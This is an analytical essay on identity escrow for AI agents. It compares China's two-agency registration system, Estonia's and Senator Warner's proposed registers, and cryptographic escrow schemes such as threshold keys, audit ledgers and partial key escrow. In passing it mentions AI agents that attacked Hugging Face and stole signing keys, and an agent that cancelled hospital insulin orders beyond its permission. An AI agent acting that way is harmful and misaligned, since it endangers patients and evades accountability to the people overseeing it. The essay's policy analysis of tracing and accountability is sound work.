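Foreign customers might object to identity escrow for the same reason they objected to Clipper. A French hospital may not want an American agency to be able to learn which purchasing agents it runs, and an American hospital may feel the same about a Chinese agency. Baker's suggestion of keeping each country's keys in that country would work fairly well for names, because a service can accept a foreign registry's signature without seeing the record. Police would then need the other country's help to open the record, which could take far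 longer than two hours.

Identity escrow also requires someone to collect a name for every agent and check that it is real. Clipper had no such requirement, because its two agencies each needed only a number and half a key for each telephone and never had to learn who had bought it. The holders in an identity escrow can still divide the information so that neither can identify anyone alone, and China has divided its identity records for AI agents between two agencies.

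## China's two-agency identity system for AI agents

In China's planned national identity system for AI agents, the Ministry of Public Security knows who a person is but not which agents that person runs. The State Information Center (SIC), a public body under the country's economic planning agency, knows which agents belong to the same person but not the person's name. The online services the agents use learn only that each agent has a verified principal.

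Almost all public information about the system comes from the paper that He and colleagues released in July 2026, and all four authors have ties to the bodies involved. Yifan He runs Red Date Technology, a Hong Kong company that helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The other three work for the SIC, the national internet registry (CNNIC) and the state service that keeps records of Chinese organisations. They disclose these interests, acknowledge the system's weaknesses, and concede that outsiders cannot reproduce it or verify their description of it.

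### How a person registers an agent

A person starts in the SIC's application, which redirects her to the ministry's national identity service. The ministry verifies who she is, partly by scanning her face and checking that a live person is in front of the camera. It then sends the SIC a confirmation and a reference number, but no name. The ministry always gives the SIC the same number for her but would give any other service a different one, so two services cannot tell from the numbers that they share a customer.

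She then installs a connector, a program supplied by the SIC, on the phone, computer or cloud account where her agent runs. The agent has its own pair of keys. It keeps the secret key and registers the public one with the SIC, which issues a credential linking that key to her. CNNIC gives the agent an address that looks like an email address. She can add more agents later without another face scan.

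When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof made from this credential. The service can check that the agent has a verified principal, and it keeps the proof as evidence of the call. Neither the proof nor the credential contains her name or the reference number. Other services may accept agents without proof.

| Holder | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
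| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the person's true identity | Any record of her agents |
| SIC | The reference number and the keys and addresses of all her agents | Her name |
| CNNIC | Each agent's address, network location and public key | Any link to a person |
| A service the agent uses | A proof for each call that required one | Her name and the reference number |

For a company or a hospital, the organisation data service takes the ministry's place. He and colleagues describe this version only briefly, because organisations' identities are mostly public.

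### How a trace works

Suppose Lin sells used cameras through an agent, and a buyer pays 8,000 yuan for a lens that never arrives. The marketplace has the proof that Lin's agent presented but doesn't know who Lin is, so the buyer has to go to the authorities.

An authority with the legal power to trace the agent first compels the SIC to look up the agent and hand over its reference number. The authority then takes that number to the ministry and compels it to supply the identity. Only the authority ever holds both pieces of information. The requests must be made in this order because the ministry doesn't know about the agent and so cannot search for it, whereas police seeking a Clipper key could have asked both escrow agents at the same time.

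To show that Lin's agent made the sale, the authority also needs the marketplace's record. If the agent did damage without presenting a proof or signing anything, investigators have to connect it to the damage with ordinary evidence, such as network logs.

The buyer has fewer options than a victim in the United States, where section 2702 lets an AI company tell a private person its customer's name. He et al. defend keeping names from private people because any private route to a name would also serve the companies and strangers the system is meant to keep out. The restriction would help the woman selling her old furniture, because her violent former partner could get nothing useful by deceiving the website. He would have to deceive the SIC and then the ministry, which is harder than deceiving a hurried employee with one forged email.

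### What the split protects

The ministry holds the names and the SIC holds the records of agents, so a hacker who copies one set, or a corrupt employee at either place, can't match names to agents. He et al. argue that this answers one of the main objections to escrow, that it creates a single store worth attacking. They are mostly right about names, though a capable intruder might get into both stores, just as the hackers who broke into American telephone companies in 2024 got into several.

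Because all of a person's agents share one reference number, the SIC can use its half alone to group them into a profile of that person, though without a name. Using a different number for each agent would avoid this, but it would also make it harder to trace all of a person's agents or shut them down together. He and colleagues leave this choice open.

Services can build profiles too, because an agent's address is the same everywhere and services that pool their records can follow it from one to the next. They cannot look up the principal's name, but they may be able to guess it. For example, an agent that books one household's medical appointments will soon reveal which household it serves. However, the proofs hide the link between one person's separate agents, so a service that guesses who is behind one of them doesn't automatically learn about the rest.

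### Both agencies belong to one state

The Chinese state can compel both agencies, which He and colleagues call the design's principal limitation. Each agency is supposed to respond only to a valid legal instrument, but no technical control would stop it from answering an improper request. If the law allowed it, officials could also combine the two sets of records in bulk.

He and colleagues do not specify the legal instrument or whether a judge has to approve it. They say "judicial and law-enforcement authorities" may trace agents, which seems to include the police. The Ministry of Public Security runs China's police, so a police investigator who has obtained the reference number from the SIC would take it to their own ministry. He and colleagues count this as a second, separate legal demand, but in practice the SIC may be the only body outside the police that has a chance to object.

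The ministry's identity service can also return real names to government agencies with special authorisation. The SIC chose to receive only reference numbers. That was a good decision for privacy, but a later government could presumably reverse it for new registrations.

Threshold schemes, in which several key holders must cooperate to recover a name, would resist abuse better, as He and colleagues admit. They say such a scheme would have meant rebuilding the national identity service, which was beyond their remit. They also expect the state would appoint the key holders.

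The paper proposes a test for whether a country should use a system like the one it describes. The harm an agent can do must have legal consequences, companies must threaten people's privacy more than the state does, and courts must credibly restrain the officials who trace agents. Where courts don't, it advises "do not deploy escrow here". Its authors decline to say whether China passes, because that would take a legal analysis outside their expertise. This omits the most important part of the assessment, because if the courts do not restrain the police and the SIC never refuses a request, the ministry has something very close to standing surveillance of every registered agent.

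### The logs and the missing notice

Each agency may log its own part of a trace. The SIC can record which agent's number it released, when and on what authority, and the ministry can record which number it resolved and when. He and colleagues say that nobody can currently combine the logs to reconstruct a whole trace, because anyone who did would hold both halves of the identity record. They withdraw any claim that every trace is auditable.

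An auditor may not need to reconstruct the whole trace, however. If both agencies also recorded the number of the legal order, the auditor could check that every lookup at the ministry matched an order and an earlier release by the SIC, without seeing any names. This would catch an official who looked up names without authority. To judge whether the order itself was justified, the auditor would also need the case file. The system does not yet have published statistics, an expiry date for the power to trace, or an independent body that can demand both logs, all of which He and colleagues present as necessary reforms.

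When an authority obtains a person's name in a legal proceeding, nobody notifies that person. He and colleagues say only the authority could, because neither agency knows that it has helped to identify someone. This is true of the SIC but hard to accept for the ministry, which has just matched a number to a name. The ministry would not know which agent was involved, but it issued that number only to the SIC. It could therefore tell the person that an authority had traced one of her agents, after a delay if the investigation required one. The Canadian Supreme Court struck down an emergency wiretap law because the law did not require this kind of notice.

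### When the trace leads to the wrong person

An agent can start sub-agents to help with a task. If the sub-agents use the same connector, they also sign with the parent's key, so their signatures look identical to the parent's. A trace then leads to the whole group, which is enough to give the police the principal's name. But the principal, like OpenAI in July, may still have to work out which agents to stop.

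The trace ends with whoever registered the agent. If the company that runs the thirty hospitals' ordering agents registered them all in its own name, the authorities would still have to ask it which hospital was involved.

Borrowed identities are a worse problem. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified people, like those that other real-name registration systems have produced. The man who rented out his passport for fifty dollars would have to show his face only once, and his customer could then register any number of agents under his identity. A trace would lead to him, and the police would then have to find the customer by ordinary detective work.

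A thief who steals an agent's secret key could also sign in its name. He et al. say an innocent principal cannot be framed for something her agent did not sign, but their analysis assumes nobody has broken into her device. This is a large assumption, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face stole signing keys.

### Urgent cases

He and colleagues describe no emergency procedure and do not say how long a trace takes. Each lookup should need only seconds of computer time, so the legal demands will probably account for most of the delay. If each agency had eight hours to answer, as companies do under the EU's emergency rule, a trace could take 16 hours even if both met the deadline. That would be much faster than the nine days it took to match the Hugging Face intruder to OpenAI, but too slow for an agent tampering with ventilators.

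The system can stop an agent faster than it can identify the agent's principal. When an authorised government agency submits a formal request, the SIC can use the reference number to block all of a person's agents without learning who the person is. The block would take effect at the agents' next call, but only at services that require a proof. The SIC could technically block someone without a request, but the rules forbid it.

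He and colleagues do not know which agencies will be allowed to request a block, how a blocked person can appeal, or whether anyone will publish figures. It is also undecided whether a block would cancel existing credentials or only prevent new ones. In an emergency, this last question matters most, because blocking only new registrations would leave the harmful agent running.

The blocking power also matters for ordinary misconduct. A marketplace can remove Lin's agent but cannot ban Lin, who can register another agent that the marketplace won't recognise as the same seller's. Bad reviews do not carry over to the new agent either. Only the SIC can exclude the person behind the agents, so a company that would once have banned a persistent cheat itself now has to persuade a government agency to act.

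After the launch, He and colleagues intend to report how often people misused agents and how often authorities traced one, if the government clears the figures for publication. They promise not to treat a count of zero as proof of success, since it could also mean that few people used the system. They do not list the time a trace takes among the figures they plan to report.

### Did it launch, and is it still voluntary?

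He and colleagues scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026. No launch appears to have been announced by early December, though the system may have opened quietly or to a limited group.

Other Chinese identity schemes for agents did begin in those months. On 26 June the market regulator announced seven national standards for connecting agents, one of which defines an identity code. The aim is to cut costs and improve security so that more businesses adopt agents, according to Cao's *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026). Officials had issued more than 2,000 codes by late July, according to the Chinese business news report *给“AI”发身份证！* (Yicai, 2026). In October the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, opened a trial network that registers agents and verifies their identities, as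 reported in 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. Both schemes appear to be separate from the two-agency system, so neither is evidence that the two-agency system has launched.

Registration in the two-agency system was voluntary when He and colleagues wrote, and no later law seems to have changed that. But a person whose bank, marketplace and tax office all demand a proof has little choice. He and colleagues say the pressure to register will grow as more services require it.

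The identity codes may become compulsory first. The June standards are only guidance, and more than 50 companies were trying them out. But 证券时报's *智能体互联“国标”发布 将统一身份认证、全程追溯* reports that Zhu Meina, an official at the market regulator, said the regulator would make the identity-code standards mandatory at a suitable time. Ma (2026), in *Beijing Signal · 29 June 2026 · The Agent’s Architecture*, also expects the change and names Beijing's Haidian district as the first pilot zone.

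A milder November notice from the industry ministry covers phones, tablets and wearable devices sold with an agent preinstalled. It requires risk assessments and tighter management of what the agent may access. The summary by 周 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, mentions no duty to register an agent's identity.

If registration in the two-agency system became compulsory, He and colleagues say, their assessment of whether it is appropriate would need to be redone. A voluntary system collects face scans and reference numbers only from people who want their agents to use certain services, while a compulsory one would collect them from everyone who runs an agent, even if only to sort their own email.

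### The case against the system

Outside experts seem to have published little about the two-agency split. The newsletter Geopolitechs comments on a related Chinese policy of May 2026 that discusses registration platforms and digital identities for agents. It interprets the policy as planning for an internet on which AI systems deal directly with one another. On this reading, identity checks are part of the network's basic infrastructure, and agents whose owners stay outside may be able to do very little.

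He and colleagues acknowledge that a critic could describe their system as "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface", meaning that companies cannot see who runs an agent but the government can. They reply that registration is voluntary, that companies really cannot get that information, and that neither agency can identify anyone alone. But they accept that every remaining safeguard depends on institutions of the same state.

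The reply is convincing about companies, hackers and stalkers, because a single database of the same names would protect people less well against all three. But the two-agency system does not help a journalist whose agent contacts sources the government dislikes. She would be safer if the record did not exist.

He and colleagues also concede that they have no technical answer to the worry about precedent. Once a state can trace agents, officials may use the power for minor offences and civil disputes as well as serious crimes. Other governments may also copy the register without the split between two agencies.

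The system does not work across borders either, because no agreement exists for other countries to recognise a Chinese agent's identity. He and colleagues think that a country whose courts restrain its police should refuse tracing requests from a country whose courts do not, unless the request meets the first country's own legal standards. They predict that agents from the two kinds of country will end up in separate economies. A European wholesaler harmed by a Chinese agent might then know that a verified person was responsible but have no way to find out who.

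### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's government has proposed a simpler register. A person could get an extra code for an agent acting on her behalf, and a shared register would link the code to her so that the authorities could check whom the agent was working for. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), citing the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, reports that the first plan also allowed companies to register and people to have several agents each. The government has since narrowed the plan to individuals with one agent each, and will see how that works before going further.

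Estonia's register would hold both the code and the person's identity, so an official would need only one lookup, which should be faster than China's two. But one dishonest official or successful hacker could expose the link between them. Daily Baltic does not report who could search the register, on what grounds, or whether anyone would review the searches. Those rules would matter more in Estonia than in China because no second agency could refuse a request.

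The published warnings concern security more than privacy. In 11 pages of comments, Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, called the draft incomplete and contradictory, said it could be dangerous in its present form and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry had approved it by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that had.

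Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, told ERR that registration would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need a strong way to prove its identity and sign documents, comparable to Estonia's ID card or the digital identities Estonians use on their phones. If a bank required a customer's ID card and PIN but let her agent in with something weaker, a thief would attack the agent. If she had given it broad authority over her account, he could then do nearly everything she could.

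The same weakness would make attribution unreliable. If an agent can give a code but cannot sign with a key, anyone who learns the code may be able to use it, and looking it up in the register will return the wrong person. In the Chinese design, the agent's key links actions to the agent, as long as nobody steals the key.

Liina Vahtras, the minister for economy and industry, says the codes are meant to help people distinguish themselves from the machines acting in their name, not to give agents identities of their own. A code could do that for Mara, the purchasing clerk who gave her agent her password. If the agent logged in with its own code, the wholesaler's records would show that an agent, rather than Mara herself, had cancelled the insulin. But Mara's agent works for a hospital, which could not register it under the narrowed plan.

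### Senator Warner's registry of trusted agents

In June 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, released a draft of the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, or AI AGENT Act, which would create a federal registry of trusted AI agents. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, the bill would also require agents to behave like fiduciaries, such as lawyers and trustees, who must put a client's interests ahead of their own.

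Warner wants agents to be "accountable to the people they serve", which is a different aim from that of the Chinese system. A fiduciary duty protects Lin if her selling agent secretly favours a marketplace that pays its developer a commission. It does not protect the buyer Lin has cheated, and an agent that helped her cheat might even be meeting its duty to her.

How much the registry would help with tracing depends on what it lists, which CBS News does not explain. If it recorded the person behind every agent, it would be a national identity register and, without a split, would carry the same risks as Estonia's. If it listed only approved products and the companies that make them, the wholesaler could find out which company to call but not which customer was responsible, much as with the signature on ChatGPT agent's web requests.

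A list of products would require no new information about ordinary users, so it would be the least intrusive of these registers. It would also be the easiest to avoid, because someone planning a fraud could run an open-weight model that no company had submitted for approval. Services could reject unlisted agents only if they recognised them as agents.

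## Escrow designs that record, limit or share each opening

If an official without legal authority asks China's State Information Center for an agent's reference number, only an employee's refusal can stop them. Cryptographers have spent about thirty years looking for stronger safeguards. They have designed identity records that no single office can open, records that nobody can open in secret, and records that cost so much to open that nobody could afford to open them all.

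### Signing without giving a name

In *Identity Escrow*, Kilian and Petrank use the example of a parking garage. The garage needs to know that a driver is a registered customer, but not her name. If someone is murdered there one night, though, the police have good reason to ask who came in. So at the gate the driver proves that she is a customer and hands over her sealed identity, with a proof that a separate escrow agency could unseal it. The garage can check this proof without being able to read the identity.

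Their more efficient designs use group signatures, which the cryptographers David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991. Each member of a group signs with her own secret key. Anyone can use the group's single public key to check that a registered member signed, but only the group's manager can find out which one.

At the medical wholesaler, it could work like this:

1. An issuer checks who the hospital is, records a number derived from the secret key of the hospital's agent, and certifies the agent as a member.
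2. When the agent places or cancels an order, it encrypts its number so that only the escrow agency can read it. It signs the order and attaches a proof that the encrypted number belongs to a certified member.
3. The wholesaler checks the signature and the proof, and keeps them.
4. If something goes wrong, the escrow agency decrypts the number and the issuer looks up who registered it.

This example uses small numbers to show how the encryption works. Every result is the remainder after dividing by 23. The escrow agency's secret key is 3, so its public key is 2³ = 8. The hospital's registered number is 6. The agent picks a random number, say 5, and sends two values: 2⁵, which leaves 9, and 6 × 8⁵, which leaves 4. To open the record, the escrow agency raises 9 to the power of its secret key, which leaves 16. It then finds the only number below 23 that leaves 4 when multiplied by 16, which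 is 6, the hospital's number. If the agent picks 2 for its next order, it sends 4 and 16 instead, so the wholesaler can't tell from these values that the same hospital is ordering again. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

The issuer and the escrow agency cannot sign as the hospital, even if they work together, because neither ever learns the agent's secret key. Kilian and Petrank acknowledged that they had not proved their schemes secure, and asked readers to take each claim as only what seemed true to them.

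The escrow agency has nothing to do until someone needs a name, so it could keep its key in a bank vault. That would protect the key from hackers but delay an urgent request made at night. The issuer must also still exist, because its list is needed to match the number 6 to a name.

A group signature does not restrict the escrow agency. If the agency obtained a copy of the wholesaler's records, it could decrypt every number in them without leaving any sign of it.

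### Requiring several holders to agree

One remedy is to divide the agency's key. The secret key in the example was 3, so one organisation could hold 1 and another 2. To open the hospital's record, the first returns 9¹, which is 9, and the second returns 9², which leaves 12. The police multiply 9 by 12, which leaves 16 as before, and use that to recover the hospital's number. Neither organisation has revealed its part of the key, so the police can open only this record.

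A threshold scheme is more flexible, because any k of n holders can open a record. To let any two of three holders open it, the designer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret key and gives each holder a different point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. To require three holders, the designer uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

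The choice of k, the number of holders who must approve an opening, affects both abuse and delay. Suppose five organisations each hold part of the key, and the police need a name at three in the morning. Each holder has a 70 per cent chance of answering within the hour, and a 10 per cent chance of approving an improper request because of bribery, carelessness or deception. The holders act independently, and someone making an improper request can wait for office hours, when all five are at work.

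| Holders needed, out of 5 | Chance that enough answer within the hour | Chance that an improper request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 41% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of the five holders to agree, instead of two, makes abuse about nine times less likely, but the police fail to get the name within the hour on about one night in six instead of one in thirty. If all five must agree, the police will usually have to wait until morning.

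Night staff would improve this trade-off. If each holder had a 95 per cent chance of answering within the hour, the police could reach at least four of the five 97.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they could reach two without night staff. Requiring four approvals instead of two would reduce the share of improper requests that succeed from one in 12 to about one in 2,000. The gain would be smaller if the night staff were junior employees under orders to answer quickly, since they might approve more bad requests.

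The figures depend heavily on the holders being independent. If one minister can order all five to cooperate, dividing the key gives no protection against that minister. A convincing forgery is also likely to deceive several holders at once, so the real chance of abuse would be higher than the table shows.

Concordium's *When the System Is Asked to Open* describes a threshold scheme that the company says can trace AI agents. Concordium runs a blockchain, a shared ledger of transactions, on which every account belongs to a person whose identity a provider has checked. To trace an account, an official body must obtain a Swiss court order and take it to three "Privacy Guardians", two of whom must each decrypt their share of an identifier. The identity provider then matches the identifier to a name. Under the assumptions in the table, two of three holders would answer within the hour 78 per cent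 of the time and approve an improper request 2.8 per cent of the time.

Concordium doesn't say how long a disclosure takes and describes no emergency exception to the court order. To show why its system is needed, it cites the theft of $285 million from Drift Protocol, a service on another blockchain, in April 2026. The theft took about 12 minutes, so a disclosure that required a court order could have helped to prosecute the attackers but not to stop them.

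The Authority can also work in reverse, using a court order and a person's name to get a list of all that person's accounts. This helps against money launderers, but it is a much broader power than tracing an agent that has done harm, and it would expose every other agent the person runs through those accounts.

Concordium also claims that its blockchain enforces the limits a principal sets for an agent: "If it wasn't permitted, it didn't happen." This could be true of payments on the blockchain, which can reject any that are too large, but not of the insulin deliveries, which the agent cancelled in the wholesaler's own ordering system.

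### Leaving evidence of each opening

If enough holders are dishonest, they can still open records secretly. In *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow*, Kohlweiss and Miers (2015) try to make the authority reveal later whose signatures it was able to open.

In their scheme, each user has a certificate that expires after a set period, such as a month. When the user renews it, the authority puts one of two keys into the new certificate. The authority can open signatures made with the first key. Nobody has the secret that matches the second key, so nobody can open signatures made with it. The authority scrambles the keys with random numbers so that the user can't tell which one she has. It must later reveal those numbers, and she can then check which key it gave her.

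A user who received the unopenable key gets mathematical proof that the authority could not have identified her from her signatures in that period. A user who received the openable key learns that the authority could have identified her, but not whether it did. The proof holds only if nobody kept the missing secret. Something outside the mathematics, such as a law, must also force the authority to reveal its random numbers. Until it does, it can abuse its power unnoticed.

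The scheme is a poor fit for tracing an unknown agent, because the authority has to choose its suspects before they sign. The wholesaler has a signature from an agent that nobody suspected, so the authority normally couldn't open it. An extension lets the authority extract a user's key at her next renewal and open her past signatures, but the authority still has to know whose key to extract. To identify an unknown signer, it might have to extract every group member's key and later admit to it. The signatures are also impractically large, at 11 to 45 kilobytes each, compared with as little as 64 bytes for an ordinary digital signature.

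In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) instead record the paperwork behind each request. They wanted to help American courts, where judges often seal surveillance orders and then forget to unseal them. They also had dishonest officials in mind, such as a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 after forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

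Their system uses a public ledger that people can add to but not change. When a judge issues an order, she posts a commitment, which is a string of characters computed from the order and a random number. The string reveals nothing about the order, but she can later prove which order it came from and can't substitute a different one. The police post a commitment to their request and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the request matches a judge's order without revealing either document. The company posts a similar proof about the data it supplied.

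Anyone can check these proofs. The prosecutor who forged signatures could not have produced a valid proof, because no judge had posted a matching order. But the system assumes that judges post honestly, and it cannot reveal a request that the police and the company both leave off the ledger. Frankle and colleagues rely on the trial judge to notice the missing entry if the evidence reaches court. The FBI's exigent letters would have been hard to detect this way, because the phone companies complied with them and many of the requests never led to a trial.

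In an emergency, the police have no court order to check their request for the name against. But the officer could post a cryptographic commitment to a short statement of reasons before the opening, and the judge could later confirm that nobody had changed the statement. The posted commitment would not reveal anything about the case to the suspect.

The same system could produce the missing American statistics on emergency powers. Each judge splits her count of emergency cases into random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends each number to a different court. A judge with 4 cases might send 9, −20 and 15. Each court adds up the numbers it receives from all the judges, and the courts combine their sums into a national total without learning any one judge's count. Frankle and colleagues tested this with 12 simulated appeals courts, which totalled the counts of 1,000 judges in under 20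 seconds. A version in which all the judges' computers calculated the total together directly took nearly eight minutes for 300 judges, and it would stop if one of them went offline.

*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, by Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, proposes a stronger guarantee for encrypted messages. Kaptchuk explains in *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* that the mathematics itself should make the master key unusable unless the police have created an audit trail. The police would have to publish some information about each warrant and a proof that the warrant follows public rules, such as a limit on the number of targets. Everybody could then see that a search had taken place, even if the judge and the police were both corrupt, and a thief who stole the police's key could not use it secretly.

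The guarantee assumes that nobody can forge an entry on the ledger, and it depends on when the police publish a warrant. If they publish it before the suspect sends a message, known methods work, though Green and colleagues call them very inefficient. The sender's software encrypts a second copy of the message that the police can read only if a published warrant covers it.

Opening a message sent before the warrant existed is far harder. It requires extractable witness encryption, which locks data so that only a particular kind of proof can unlock it, here a proof that the police have published a valid warrant. Cryptographers think a general-purpose version is unlikely to exist. Green and colleagues also prove that any system with the same guarantee for old messages would amount to a specialised form of this encryption, so other designs would face the same difficulty. They conclude that access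 to past messages may be inherently open to abuse, and they don't propose deploying their designs.

Tracing an AI agent almost always means opening an old record, because the agent signs before anyone knows it has done harm. A practical system would therefore have to rely on people again. Five key holders could promise not to help open a record until they see an entry on the ledger. But if any three of them were enough to open a record, three dishonest holders could break that promise and open one without entering it on the ledger.

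### Making each opening expensive

Requiring a lot of computation for each opening can limit the number of openings even when the officials are dishonest. In the 1990s the cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed partial key escrow, in which the authorities receive only part of each user's key and must find the missing bits by trying every combination. The police could have enough computing power to do this for a few suspects but not for the whole population.

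Wright and Varia apply a similar idea to telephone records in *A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata* (2018). They estimate that finding a 53-bit key costs $8. If each person makes 100 calls a month and each call has its own key, following one suspect would cost about $10,000 a year and following 300 million Americans would cost $2.88 trillion.

The costs below are based on their $8 estimate, doubled for each additional missing bit. The times assume the police have a computer cluster that tests 10 trillion keys a second.

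| Missing bits | Cost of one opening | Cost of a million | Average time for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | $8 | $8 million | 7.5 minutes |
| 60 | $1,024 | $1 billion | 16 hours |
| 63 | $8,192 | $8.2 billion | 5.3 days |
| 66 | $65,536 | $66 billion | 43 days |

A price per key that protects telephone records is far too low to protect names. The police would need 1,200 keys to follow one person's calls for a year, but only one to learn who is behind an agent. At $8 each, they could identify 300 million people for $2.4 billion, which a large government could afford. Raising that total to trillions of dollars, the cost of following as many people's calls for a year, would require about 63 missing bits. Each search would then take more than five days on average, compared with at most 32 hours for 60 missing bits. If the hospital's patients had two days of insulin left, the name would probably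 come too late.

A hundred such clusters working together could cut the average 63-bit search to about 77 minutes, using roughly the same electricity. The largest AI companies may already have enough computing power for this, though a small hosting firm would not. Time-lock puzzles, which Shamir developed with Ronald Rivest and David Wagner, remove this advantage because each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. However, this also means that nobody could speed one up in an emergency.

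The protection also weakens as computers improve. If the cost of testing a key halved every two and a half years, an opening that costs $8,192 today would cost $8 in 25 years. Anyone who had stolen a copy of the sealed records could wait for the cost to fall, and many of the names in them would still be correct.

An earlier design by Wright and Varia adds a large fixed cost. GCN (2018) reported that a user of their system would first have to solve a "gatekeeper" puzzle costing between $100 million and several billion dollars, and then pay $1,000 to $1 million for each message. At the lowest prices, opening one message would cost just over $100 million, and opening a million would cost $1.1 billion, or $1,100 each. The fixed cost would keep out most criminals and most police forces. An agency that had paid it would have a strong incentive to use the system as much as possible before its designers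 changed the puzzle, which Varia suggested doing every year or two.

Bellare and Goldwasser (1996), in *Encapsulated Key Escrow*, point out other weaknesses in partial escrow. The authorities cannot tell whether the bits a user deposited belong to her key. In some versions, they can also work out the missing bits before they have any right to the deposited ones. A government could do this for years, and its successor could then seize the deposited bits and open everybody's records at once.

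One design puts the whole key in a sealed "time capsule" that takes a known amount of computing to open, and divides the capsule among several trustees. Each trustee can check that its part belongs to a genuine capsule. The authorities cannot start the computation until enough trustees hand over their parts. In an emergency, however, they must wait for the trustees and then for the computation.

Julia Social, an American company, says it uses such a combination in not.bot, a service with which people sign content under an alias. According to its *Law Enforcement and Accountability*, the company needs a specific signature and a valid legal demand before it will identify anyone. It finds the matching record number and asks an independent firm, Praxis Escrow, for the encrypted identity, which takes about five business days. When the user enrolled, the company deliberately erased some bits of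 the record's key, so it then spends three to seven days searching for them on computers that never connect to the internet. The whole process takes about nine to fourteen days.

According to Julia Social, "There is no expedited process." Even the fastest opening would take about as long as OpenAI and Hugging Face needed to match their findings without any escrow. The police would then receive a name, birthdate, gender and nationality, but no telephone number or address, so they would still have to find the person before asking her to switch off a faulty agent.

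The company says that its limits are "structural, not policy decisions that could change". The missing bits restrict everyone, including its own staff, but the company does not say how many are missing, so outsiders can't calculate how hard a search would be for somebody with more computers. Other limits do depend on policy. Only a contract prevents Praxis from releasing records in bulk, and the company could presumably erase fewer bits when it enrols new users.

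### Escrowed profiles for AI agents

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose escrow specifically for AI agents. Their plan came out of a workshop in August 2026 with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. An agent would register with a third party, which would link the agent to its principal and give it a different pseudonym for each service.

The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, listing the underlying AI model and its evaluations, the provider, the principal, what the agent may do and who approved that. A service could ignore the profile for a small purchase, or require part of it before a large money transfer. A neutral third party could keep the sensitive parts in escrow and disclose them "in whole or in part" through due process of law if the agent caused harm.

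Partial disclosure would help the wholesaler. If the profile showed that the agent had permission to place orders but not to cancel them, the wholesaler could reverse the cancellations at once, without learning which hospital was involved. It could also warn the agent's provider, which might find the fault and stop other agents from making the same mistake.

Hadfield and colleagues don't specify who could order a disclosure in an emergency, how quickly the registry must answer, or whether anyone would tell the principal. They allow escrowed data to be released after an agent has caused harm, which might exclude a case where nobody has been hurt yet, such as when patients still have two days of insulin left. The registry could also become a list of who runs every agent unless its operators divided or encrypted the links between agents and principals.

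The plan needs no new law and could start with voluntary adoption by industry. Copying is one difficulty, because one registered agent can become a thousand within seconds. Hadfield and colleagues want the system to track an agent's copies and what each may do, whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

### Judging whether an emergency is real

*A Call for Reciprocal Negotiated Accountability* (Hardman, 2021) proposes escrow for anonymous users of social networks. The network keeps a user's encrypted name, and a separate escrow service keeps the key. If the network finds the user guilty of abuse, it sends the proof to the escrow service, which releases the key. This may work for bullying, because the evidence is in the messages the user posted.

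A computer can verify that a judge signed an order, that three of five holders approved an opening, or that an officer posted her reasons at 02:10. But the evidence of an emergency, such as how much insulin is in a hospital's refrigerator, is usually outside the system, where the computer cannot check it. Frankle and colleagues concede that no technical measure can guarantee that a record matches what happened. An FBI agent who signed a false exigent letter could also have posted a valid commitment to the same false statement. The ledger would have preserved that statement for a later investigation, but the agent would already have had the telephone records.

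Requiring a long search for each opening doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones either. The search takes 16 hours whether the danger is real or invented. The delay does more harm when the danger is real, because the patients may not be able to wait as long as a stalker with a forged request can.

Several key holders could do better if each checked something different. One could call the police station back, another could ask the hospital how much insulin it had left, and a third could ask the AI company whether suspending the agent had ended the danger. If all three read only the officer's form, their approvals are little better than one, and may be worse if each holder assumes the others have checked, as the FBI agents and the telephone companies' employees did.
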